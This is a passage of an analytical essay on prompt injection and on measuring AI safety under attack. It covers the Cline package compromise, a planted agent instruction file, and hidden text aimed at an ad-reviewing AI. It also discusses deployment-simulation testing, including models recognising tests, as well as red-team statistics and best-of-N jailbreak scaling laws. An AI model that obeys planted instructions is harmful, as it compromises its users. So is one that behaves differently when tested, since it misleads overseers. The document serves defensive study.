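On 17 February someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's software. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, confirms that the credential was stolen and that the only change to the package made it install another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traced the break-in to an instruction planted in the title of a GitHub issue. By Khan's dates, the flaw had been closed eight days before the altered package appeared, so the attacker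 had probably taken the credential earlier.

The package stayed available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. That figure doesn't establish that 4,000 machines were compromised, because one machine can download a package several times and some downloads never lead to an installation. OpenClaw is a legitimate product, but it has full access to the computer it runs on, and the people who received it had not agreed to install it. The attacker could have used the same credential to distribute something much worse.

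The people affected were customers of the company that ran the agent and had never used the agent themselves. The attacker was a stranger who could send it text. The agent presumably handled many honest bug reports correctly, but that did not protect the customers once it received one with a hostile title.

### Planted files and a fraudulent advertisement

Other cases involve real attackers but no confirmed harm. Coding agents often look for a file of standing instructions in the folder where they are working. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, a firm called Forever Security found such a file in a customer's downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it contained instructions for any agent that read it to install malware and send away the credentials that kept the user logged in.

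Forever Security says it stopped the attack before meaningful damage occurred. It could not determine how the file arrived and assumed a compromised website had placed it there. When it tried the file on OpenAI's Codex and on Claude Code, both agents followed its instructions. The firm's account is the only evidence of the attack, but the file's purpose is clear.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" that the team found in December 2025. The page contained hidden text telling an AI reviewer that the advertisement had already passed its checks. Unit 42 considered this the first reported real attempt to deceive an AI system that reviews advertisements, but said it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed reviewer.

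These cases differ in how far the attack got, and it helps to see that side by side.

| Case | Who chose the input | What the system did | Confirmed harm | Who established it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Users with a false cover story | Carried out most of the steps of the intrusions | A handful of successful intrusions | Anthropic |
| Cline, 2026 | A stranger writing a GitHub issue | Acted on an instruction in the title | About 4,000 downloads of an altered package | Cline and outside researchers |
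| Planted instruction file | Unknown | Unclear on the customer's machine; two agents obeyed in tests | None reported | Forever Security |
| Military glasses advertisement | A fraudulent advertiser | Unknown | None confirmed | Unit 42 |

### Demonstrations by researchers

Much of the news about prompt injection concerns researchers attacking systems to expose their weaknesses. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) described how LayerX got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their safeguards. A month later, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. The targets included Claude for Chrome, and one attack worked by corrupting an agent's memory.

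In a test described in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, researchers at Salt Labs emailed a disguised instruction to Manus, an agent with access to a Gmail account. Manus ran the code in the message before warning its owner about it. The code was harmless, and the flaw has since been fixed.

A demonstration proves that someone could make the system fail, which matters to developers, but it doesn't add hostile inputs to the system's ordinary traffic unless someone copies it. Unit 42 noted that researchers had demonstrated severe attacks, while earlier real-world reports described mostly minor ones, such as job applications containing hidden requests to hire the applicant. It argued that its own findings showed attackers moving to more serious aims. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against these attacks, but Google's scan supports at least part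 of the claim, since it found that the malicious category was growing after a crude start.

### How agents let more people supply inputs

A chatbot that only answers its user receives input from one person at a time, so if that user is honest, an attacker cannot supply any of its input. If the same model is connected to the web, anyone who can publish a page may supply part of its input. If it is connected to an inbox, anyone who knows the address can write to it. A coding agent may read files, packages and bug reports from people its user doesn't know. In Carlsmith's terms, each new connection makes it harder to prevent the system from receiving inputs outside the safe set $X$.

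In a survey by the company Menlo, quoted in TechRadar's article on Manus, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to their web browsers, 31% to their messaging apps and 20% to their financial accounts. Gavish (2026) warned in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that planted data can sometimes influence an assistant without any direct input from the user.

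The number of documents an agent reads for each task matters too. Let $q$ be the share of web pages with planted instructions and $k$ the number of pages an agent reads. If the agent read pages at random, its chance of meeting at least one planted instruction would be

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If $q$ is one in 124,000, as Khodayari and colleagues found, and an agent reads 50 pages for each task, about one task in 2,500 would include planted text. Only a tiny fraction of that text tries to extract secrets. If the fraction is the same in Common Crawl as in their full collection, an agent would encounter such text in about one task in three million. A service that ran 10 million of these tasks a day would still encounter it about three times a day.

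Agents do not visit pages at random, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Khodayari and colleagues found planted text less often on the most popular sites, which would lower the risk, but more often on job listings and shopping sites, where people may well send an agent. The calculation doesn't apply to email, because attackers can choose which inboxes to target and a scan of the public web doesn't include their messages.

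### Why the attackers' share is hard to know

Developers hold the logs that would settle the question, and they publish little from them. Even complete access would leave a difficulty. Suppose that a monitor flags a fraction $r$ of hostile conversations and a fraction $f$ of ordinary ones. If attackers make up a share $e$ of the traffic, the monitor flags

$$F = er + (1-e)f$$

of all conversations. A developer who sees $F$ at 1% might have no attackers and a monitor that wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in a hundred. She might equally have a monitor that never flags an ordinary user but misses half the attackers, who make up 2% of her traffic. She can't tell the two situations apart without knowing $r$ and $f$.

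Reading the flagged conversations would show roughly how many are false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues checked their matches in a similar way and had to throw out more than half. It is much harder to learn how many attackers the monitor missed, because a successful attack may look like an ordinary conversation with a satisfied customer, whereas a failed one often leaves a refusal in the log. Prompt injection can be harder still to spot, because the user may never see the planted instruction and the attacker has no reason to report it.

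Even a careful reader sometimes cannot tell an attack from legitimate work, because a security firm that really was testing a client's network might send Claude much the same messages as GTG-1002 did. Anthropic recognised the GTG-1002 campaign from its sustained activity. A smaller group that used the same cover story once, against one target, would have left far less activity to detect.

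## What testing on typical inputs can establish

A developer who can't tell how many attackers use her system can still measure how it behaves with ordinary users. They supply most of her traffic, and she can run their conversations through a new model before releasing it. OpenAI has published the most thorough test of this approach so far.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations people had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about a tool's results. The team used these counts to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in each way, then checked the forecast by running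 the same graders on real traffic after release.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The GPT-5.4 forecast is a better test because the team finalized it before looking at the outcomes, although the model was already public by then.

The team compared deployment simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI used in its safety reports, all real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It used each method to predict whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common with the next model. In 13 cases the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned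 extremist content. No model had failed on any of those prompts, so the results showed no change.

Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the forecast and measured rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, so a forecast that got only the rough size of each rate right would also correlate well. Outperforming a forecast that rates will not change is harder. The data did not support the team's registered hypothesis (H1) that the simulation would do this for GPT-5.4 (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was not better on average. It did better in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it was closer in 8 of 11.

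The largest error was in "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The no-change forecast was 11.0. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that no error would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly.

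The method also worked with old public data, though less accurately. The team replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 through three of the models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. This suggests that ordinary users' requests change slowly enough for conversations a year old or older to be a useful guide to their experience of a new model.

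### Attackers in a replayed conversation

Replay is a good way to address the worry that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each standard test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Replayed conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on this measure and two others. A deceptive system would therefore find it much harder to tell a replay from deployment than to tell an ordinary test from deployment.

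Replay helps much less with outside attackers, because the conversations come from users of the previous model. Some of those users were attackers, but they wrote their inputs to defeat that model and had not been able to study the new one.

Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on openings from GPT-5.2's users and on openings from GPT-5.4's own users. The difference accounts for the factor of 2.5 that would remain with a perfect replica of the product, so the change of audience had a modest effect on the measured rates. But the measurements of GPT-5.4 ended three weeks after its release, and attackers may need longer to find a new method and share it. They also warn against treating their results as evidence about models with very different abilities, which are the models attackers would have most reason to study anew.

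The simulation replaces only one reply, so an attacker who would respond to a refusal by rephrasing his request doesn't get the chance. In early experiments, the team found that simulating more turns did little to improve its forecasts, but those were forecasts of average rates, and a few persistent attackers have little effect on an average.

The sample also omits many of the places where attackers might be. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, the API, and the coding agent Codex. The spies Anthropic caught in 2025 were using a coding agent, and an attached file can carry a planted instruction. The team replayed about 120,000 Codex sessions in a separate experiment, but those came from OpenAI's own employees.

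The study also suggests that ordinary and difficult inputs can give different pictures of the same models. Across all 27 comparisons of disallowed content, including those where little changed, the results on difficult prompts moved in the same direction as the real rates in 16. A developer who knew the real rates exactly would therefore have predicted correctly in only 16 cases whether the new model would do better or worse on the difficult prompts. Older models had failed on these prompts, which were not new attacks, and three of the disagreements are the extremism results in which no model failed. Still, an improvement for typical users is weak evidence of an improvement on inputs selected because a model had failed on them.

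Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%. A service with 10 million conversations a day would have such a failure about once a day, and the developer would probably have had no warning.

### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test that finds no failures should change anyone's mind. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. Kaur says the mathematics is elementary and builds on a 1983 result in medical statistics, so readers can check it themselves.

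Kaur compares two possibilities about a model. Either it gives a harmful reply to a fraction $p_u$ of the test prompts, or it does so at a lower, acceptable rate $p_s$. If replies to different prompts are independent, a model with harm rate $p$ gives no harmful reply to $n$ prompts with probability $(1-p)^n$. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is therefore

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

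A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely under both possibilities, so it is not evidence for either. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly a clean result favours the safer possibility.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. If the worse model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 prompts and the better one once in 2,000, the worse model is $(0.999/0.9995)^{520}$, or 0.77, times as likely to pass all 520. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the test should put 44% on the worse one after a pass, so a developer's report that her model passed would barely change a careful reader's mind.

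The result depends heavily on how rare the failure is. In each row below, the better model fails half as often as the worse one.

| Harm rate of the worse model | Chance that it passes all 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio after a clean result | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
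| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

If the worse model fails once in 100 prompts, 520 prompts with no harmful replies are strong evidence for the better model. Kaur uses this to argue against people who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. A single harmful reply among the 520 would still favour the better model, though less strongly, because the worse model should have given about five. If the worse model fails once in 1,000 prompts, a single harmful reply favours the worse model more strongly than a clean result would favour the better one.

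The ratio also depends on which models are compared. Kaur's better model fails half as often as the worse one, so the two are hard to tell apart. If the better model never failed, the ratio at a failure rate of one in 1,000 would be 0.59 instead of 0.77. That is stronger evidence, but most people would still want more before trusting the model with anything dangerous.

The same formula applies to OpenAI's much larger samples. A million clean conversations would give a ratio of 0.61 between failure rates of one in a million and one in two million. For rates of one in 10 million and one in 20 million, the ratio would be 0.95. Very large samples of ordinary traffic can therefore establish that a failure is rare among typical users, but only down to some rate, because no company can collect unlimited conversations. Researchers have also tried to extrapolate from failures in a few attempts to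 failures in many, which requires additional assumptions.

### Three conditions for trusting a test

A large enough sample is only one of the things a test needs. Kaur sets out three conditions for inferring how a system will behave in deployment from how it behaved in a test:

- Statistical sufficiency: the sample is large enough to separate a real difference in safety from chance.
- Distributional validity: the test inputs represent the inputs that the system will receive in deployment.
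- Structural generalisation: good behaviour extends beyond the particular prompts in the test, so that passing reflects a general property of the system.

The effective sample size is often smaller than the number of prompts. Test writers tend to produce groups of similarly worded prompts, and a model that refuses one prompt in a group will probably refuse the rest. If each group has ten prompts and the results within groups have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 274 independent ones. Results also depend on whether the developer counts prompts or responses. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. That number would have been more informative about deployment, because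 users receive individual responses.

To examine the second condition, Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. We would expect this of collections of harmful requests, and it shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic. They could still be close to what real attackers send, as their designers intended. Checking this would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is publicly available. Kaur considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

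By contrast, a replay of real conversations satisfies distributional validity very well for typical users but poorly for attackers. The third condition is also harder to meet with attackers, since someone who is refused can look for wording that the test did not include.

Kaur generalises the formula by replacing the harm rate with the chance that a testing procedure elicits harm from a model. Suppose a team of skilled testers would break a bad model 90% of the time and a good model 10% of the time. If one attempt fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.11, about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts provide in the one-in-1,000 example. These percentages are invented, and a failed attempt would provide no evidence if the testers were just as likely to break the good model. But where attackers are the concern, testers who can find failures may provide far more evidence than a larger sample of prompts.

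### From typical users to attackers

Kaur also argues that no amount of clean testing can, by itself, put an upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. A system could fail only on inputs that the test almost never includes but that make up almost all of deployment. It would pass the test and fail nearly all the time in use. To rule this out, we need a *linking assumption*, a premise that connects the test inputs to the deployment inputs.

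The simplest linking assumption limits how much more common any input can be among attackers than among typical users. Let $P(x)$ be the share of typical inputs that are exactly $x$, and $A(x)$ the share of attackers' inputs that are exactly $x$. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the system fails when it receives $x$. The failure rates for typical users and for attackers are then

$$p = \sum_x P(x)f(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad a = \sum_x A(x)f(x).$$

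Now suppose that no input is more than $M$ times as common among attackers as among typical users, so that $A(x) \le M\,P(x)$ for every $x$. Replacing each $A(x)$ with the larger quantity $M\,P(x)$ gives

$$a \le \sum_x M\,P(x)f(x) = Mp.$$

The system's failure rate with attackers is at most $M$ times its rate with typical users. If it fails in one typical conversation in a million and $M$ is 10,000, attackers succeed at most 1% of the time. In the imaginary chatbot with 10 million conversations a day, 1,000 of them hostile, attackers would cause at most 10 failures a day, about as many as everybody else. To cause the 200 failures in the original example, they would have to send some failing input at least 200,000 times as often per conversation as typical users do.

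An attacker might pick 10,000 ordinary prompts at random, try them all, and send the one that works best. The people who submitted one photo after another to Not Hotdog did something similar. The chance that any particular prompt is among his 10,000 is at most 10,000 times its share of typical traffic, so the bound holds with $M$ = 10,000. If ordinary prompts are all he has, a low failure rate on typical inputs is real protection against him.

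*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses the same condition to study how badly a model might serve some group of people within its data when nobody has specified the group in advance. It calculates the highest average loss among all groups that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population. If a failure either happens or doesn't, and its overall rate is $p$, the worst group's rate can be as high as $p/\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. This is the bound above with $M = 1/\alpha$. Setting $M$ to 10,000 therefore means assuming that attackers send the same mixture of inputs as some group of typical users that makes up one ten-thousandth of the traffic.

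Li and colleagues chose much larger groups. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they set $\alpha$ at 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. That corresponds to an $M$ of 20 and is easy to defend because those patients are already in the data. There is no similar basis for choosing a particular $M$ for attackers, who can send inputs that no typical user has sent.

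A closer precedent comes from the theory of online learning, which studies systems that learn while an opponent chooses their data. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) limits the opponent to distributions whose density is at most $1/\sigma$ times that of a uniform distribution, which prevents the opponent from putting most of the weight on one worst-case input. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) uses the same limit and extends its results to other known distributions. The opponent can adapt to everything the learner does, so the condition can hold even against a clever attacker. But the theorems assume this limit, and somebody would still have to show that real attackers stay within it.

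### Strings that ordinary users never type

The assumption fails for an input that typical users never send. Suppose an attacker uses a computer to find a meaningless string that always makes the chatbot misbehave. Typical users never type it, so $P(x) = 0$, and if attackers send it at all, no finite $M$ satisfies $A(x) \le M\,P(x)$. The string also adds nothing to $p$, because $p$ counts only failures on inputs that typical users send. The chatbot's typical failure rate could therefore be one in a million, or zero, while attackers who know the string succeed every time.

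The bound is of little use even when $P(x)$ is slightly above zero. With a typical failure rate of one in a million, $Mp$ reaches 1 when $M$ is a million, so the bound on the attackers' success rate is 100%, which rules nothing out. If one attacker in ten pastes the same jailbreak from a forum, $M$ can be as low as 10,000 only if at least one typical conversation in 100,000 contains exactly the same text. About 100 ordinary users of the imaginary chatbot would have to write it by chance every day. Shared jailbreaks are usually far too long for that to happen.

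We could try to keep the assumption by comparing kinds of input instead of exact strings. Li and colleagues do something similar when they define groups by a few attributes, such as age or prompt length, and estimate the average loss for each combination. For example, we could group jailbreaks that resemble role-playing requests with ordinary role-playing requests. That group might be only a few hundred times as common among attackers as among typical users, which would make $M$ small.

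This version also assumes that the system fails equally often on attackers' and typical users' inputs of the same kind. That assumption is false because attackers choose the inputs within a kind that make the system fail. A developer could find that her chatbot handles 99.99% of role-playing requests properly and still know little about how it will handle one that an attacker spent a week writing.

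The assumption that future inputs will resemble past ones holds better for some hostile text. Much of the planted text that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web follows a few templates and stays in place for a long time. An agent that browsed the web last year has probably already visited many of the pages it will visit this year. Replaying its old sessions would therefore test it fairly well against this planted text, but not against an email that somebody writes next month for that agent alone.

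### When average errors reveal the nearest one

In one case from research on image classifiers, average behaviour does give precise information about an attacker's best input. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of changing a picture that a classifier already gets right. One adds random noise to every pixel. The other searches, as an attacker would, for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong.

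A computer stores a small colour picture as a list of numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, have 3,072 dimensions. Suppose that near a particular picture the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall. Random noise pushes the picture in all directions at once, and only the part of the push that points at the wall can cause an error. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each dimension and causes an error with probability $\mu$, below one half, the distance to the wall must be

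$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Ford and colleagues give an example with $\sigma$ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. The nearest error is then at a distance of 0.23, according to the formula. Typical noise of this strength moves a CIFAR-10 picture much farther, a distance of 5.54, because many tiny changes add up across 3,072 dimensions. An attacker who moves the picture straight toward the nearest error can therefore cause an error with a change more than 20 times smaller than typical noise. In three dimensions, typical noise would move the point only 0.17, and the attacker would have no such advantage.

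The formula also shows that the distance to the nearest error grows slowly as average performance improves. If the error rate in the same noise fell 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, that distance would rise only from 0.23 to 0.48, so an attacker would need a change about twice as large.

Real classifiers do not have flat boundaries, so the team tested how closely these classifiers follow the formula. For pictures from CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and then searched for the nearest error. Most of the distances they measured were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. These distances are upper limits, because the search may miss nearer errors. The clearest exception was a classifier trained on attacks, whose errors were further away than predicted.

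The team also used noise to test several published defences that other researchers had already broken. None of them improved the classifier's accuracy in noise, so a simple test of average accuracy would have warned their inventors early that the defences did not work.

### What the noise result assumes

The formula relies on the boundary being roughly flat near the picture and on the noise leaving the correct answer unchanged. The boundary is not always flat. A classifier of handwritten digits trained on attacks withstood small deliberate changes better but was no better in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a boundary that was not flat.

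They also prove, without assuming flatness, that for any classifier with an error rate of $\mu$ in this kind of noise, at least half of the noisy pictures are within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This follows from the geometry of the normal distribution. The distance is measured from the noisy pictures, so the result doesn't establish how close the nearest error is to the original, clean picture. It also gives only a maximum distance, so a low error rate in noise does not prove that there are no errors nearby.

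The noise result does not carry over to ordinary traffic. It depends on the fact that noise can turn a picture into any other nearby picture, including the attacker's, even if the chance of any particular one is tiny. A test on clean pictures does not cover those nearby pictures. Ford and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was right about 95% of clean pictures and was still easy to fool with small changes.

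Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a similar split in an artificial visual task where they knew the correct answer for every possible picture. With nearly unlimited training data, the classifier's ordinary errors were mostly on borderline pictures that people would also find hard. An attacker, however, could cause errors almost everywhere, and these were often obvious. When the attacker could use only pictures that the task could produce, these errors fell by 90%, and most of the rest were borderline cases too. Good average performance therefore protected the classifier fairly well against an attacker limited to typical inputs, but did little against one who could use other inputs.

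### Random changes to text

Language models have no exact equivalent of the noise result. A small amount of noise leaves a picture of a dog looking like a dog, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers have instead tried replacing tokens at random and obtained a limited guarantee.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies safety detectors, which are models that judge whether a prompt is harmful. Its detector averages its scores over many randomly altered copies of a prompt. That average can be used to calculate the lowest score an attacker could produce by changing a given number of tokens in the prompt. If that score is above the threshold for blocking, no attack of that size can evade the detector.

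The method makes a version of the linking assumption true by design. Random replacement can turn the original prompt and the attacker's version into the same altered text, which limits how much more likely the attack can make any altered text. The limit loosens with every token the attacker changes, and the guarantee covers only a few changed tokens. For a detector that used GPT-4o on AdvBench requests, it covered an average of 2.02. When the attacker could change only a reserved stretch of text added to the prompt, the guarantee covered an average of 6.41 tokens for a detector that used the smaller model Llama-3-8B.

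Real attackers can use many more tokens than the proof covers. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 added tokens are enough to make a harmful request look harmless to a detector. When they attacked randomised defences with 20 tokens, measured robustness was still 62% to 88%, but they think the randomness made real weaknesses hard for the attack to find. The detector's true robustness is unknown between the handful of tokens that the proof covers and the 20 that they tried.

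The guarantee also covers only the detector with its random changes, not the chat model behind it. No comparable result seems to be known for an ordinary chat model that answers whatever users type. Theorems about whether a bad input must exist address a different question, since they do not start from how often a model fails for typical users. To apply Ford and colleagues' approach to a chatbot, a developer would first have to define which texts are "near" a given prompt. An attacker's new jailbreak need not be near any typical prompt, as long as it gets him a useful answer.

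## Measuring failure by the attacker's effort

An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request or resend it unchanged, which may get a different reply because chatbots choose their words partly at random. The imaginary chatbot failed in 20% of its hostile conversations, but that figure doesn't account for how many conversations one attacker is willing to have.

Researchers usually report an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests on a list that an attack gets the model to comply with. Suppose two models each score 9% on a list of 100 requests, with one attempt at each. The first model always complies with nine of the requests and never with the other 91. The second complies with every request 9% of the time. After 100 attempts at each request, an attacker would still have nine answers from the first model and almost certainly all 100 from the second.

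The attack success rate at $N$ attempts, or ASR@N, is the share of requests on which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds. If request $i$ succeeds with probability $\theta_i$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all $N$ fail with probability $(1-\theta_i)^N$. For a list of $K$ requests,

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\right].$$

The two models have the same ASR@1, but their ASR@100 is 9% and 99.99%. How fast the rate rises with more attempts depends on how the chances $\theta_i$ vary across requests.

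### A law for repeated attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out how the attack success rate climbs with repeated attempts. Their method, SABER, assumes that the chances $\theta_i$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, give an average of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\alpha$ is below 1 and $\beta$ is larger, most requests have a small chance of success and a few have a large one.

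The derivation takes three steps. A request with chance $\theta$ survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$, so the share of requests that survive is the average of this quantity over the Beta distribution. The density of that distribution is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$, and multiplying it by $(1-\theta)^N$ only raises the second exponent:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\int_0^1 \theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta+N-1}\,d\theta.$$

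Here $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the distribution's total probability 1, so it equals the same integral with $N=0$. The integral itself is therefore $B(\alpha,\beta+N)$. Writing the result with the gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends factorials to fractions, gives

$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}.$$

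When $N$ is large, the last fraction is close to $N^{-\alpha}$, so

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The share of requests that still resist therefore shrinks as a power of the number of attempts, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it shrink faster. (One passage in the paper states the reverse, but the formula leaves no doubt.)

Feng and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$ in simulations of their method, which means an attempt succeeds 9.1% of the time on average. The table compares a model with these values to one that complies 9.1% of the time on every request.

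| Attempts per request | ASR@N when chances vary ($\alpha = 0.4$, $\beta = 4$) | ASR@N when every request has the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | about 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | about 100% |

The first column rises more slowly because the easy requests succeed early, leaving the hard ones. Under this distribution, about 30% of requests have a chance of success below 1% per attempt, and about 12% have a chance below one in 1,000. With each tenfold increase in attempts, the attacker succeeds on about 60% of the remaining requests. Succeeding on 95% of all requests would take roughly 6,600 attempts at each.

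Two testers could correctly report failure rates of 9% and 89% for the same model and the same attack if they allowed the attacker different amounts of effort. The 89% figure is more relevant for a model that anybody can query automatically.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, and the law offers a way round it. A tester makes $n$ attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. She then starts from the ASR@n that she observed and extrapolates:

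$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automatic judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true rates, then predicted ASR@1000 from a sample of 100 of those attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. That figure appears in the paper's abstract and matches the average of the 12 errors in its main results, though the introduction gives 1.25.

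A simpler method had an average error of 12.04 points. It used the fraction of successes in the 100 attempts as each request's true chance of success, so it assumed that a request that never succeeded in 100 attempts never would. This is a bad assumption because a request with a 1% chance per attempt has a 37% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, but will almost certainly succeed within 1,000.

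The predictions understated the risk in nine of the 12 combinations, and the largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the actual figure was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency but have not explained it. By their statistical test, the Beta distribution fitted only nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many requests seemed to succeed almost always or almost never.

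The simulations suggest that testers with a limited number of attempts get better estimates by spreading them over many requests. With a total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most precise at about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. The method becomes less accurate with fewer requests, but only slowly. Cutting the list from 159 requests to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 points to 2.9.

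The law makes the strong assumption that every request has some chance of getting through, since under a Beta distribution no chance is exactly zero. ASR@N therefore always approaches 100% as N grows. But some requests may be impossible to get through with a given attack, for instance because a filter catches every version. Feng and colleagues show that if a share $\pi$ of requests is like this, ASR@N levels off at $1-\pi$. With a hundred attempts, a tester can't distinguish a chance of zero from one in 100,000, so she has to assume one or the other when she extrapolates.

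### Attacks that change places

The ranking of attacks or models can change with the number of attempts $N$, so results from one attempt don't reliably show which is worse. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that used a language model trained to write jailbreaks did better on the first attempt than one that only made random changes to the surface of the request. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker.

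The fitted distributions explain the reversal. They imply a first-attempt success rate of about 27% for the trained attacker and 15% for the random changes. But the trained attacker's $\alpha$ was only 0.16, compared with 0.37 for the random changes. The trained attacker worked very well on some requests and hardly ever on others, so repeated attempts added little. A developer who ranked the two attacks by ASR@1 would defend against the wrong one if her attackers were willing to make many attempts.

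The paper also considers attempts mixed with ordinary traffic. If a share $p_h$ of $N$ messages is hostile and every hostile message is an attempt at the same request, the law applies with $Np_h$ in place of $N$. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, if the attackers behind the imaginary chatbot's 1,000 hostile conversations a day all wanted the same thing, they would have an 89% chance of getting it within a day. If each wanted something different, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

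### Faster growth under stronger attacks

A power law is slow because some requests are almost perfectly safe. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, ask what happens when an attack leaves no such requests. They replace the Beta distribution with a weaker assumption about its safest end and obtain, for large $N$,

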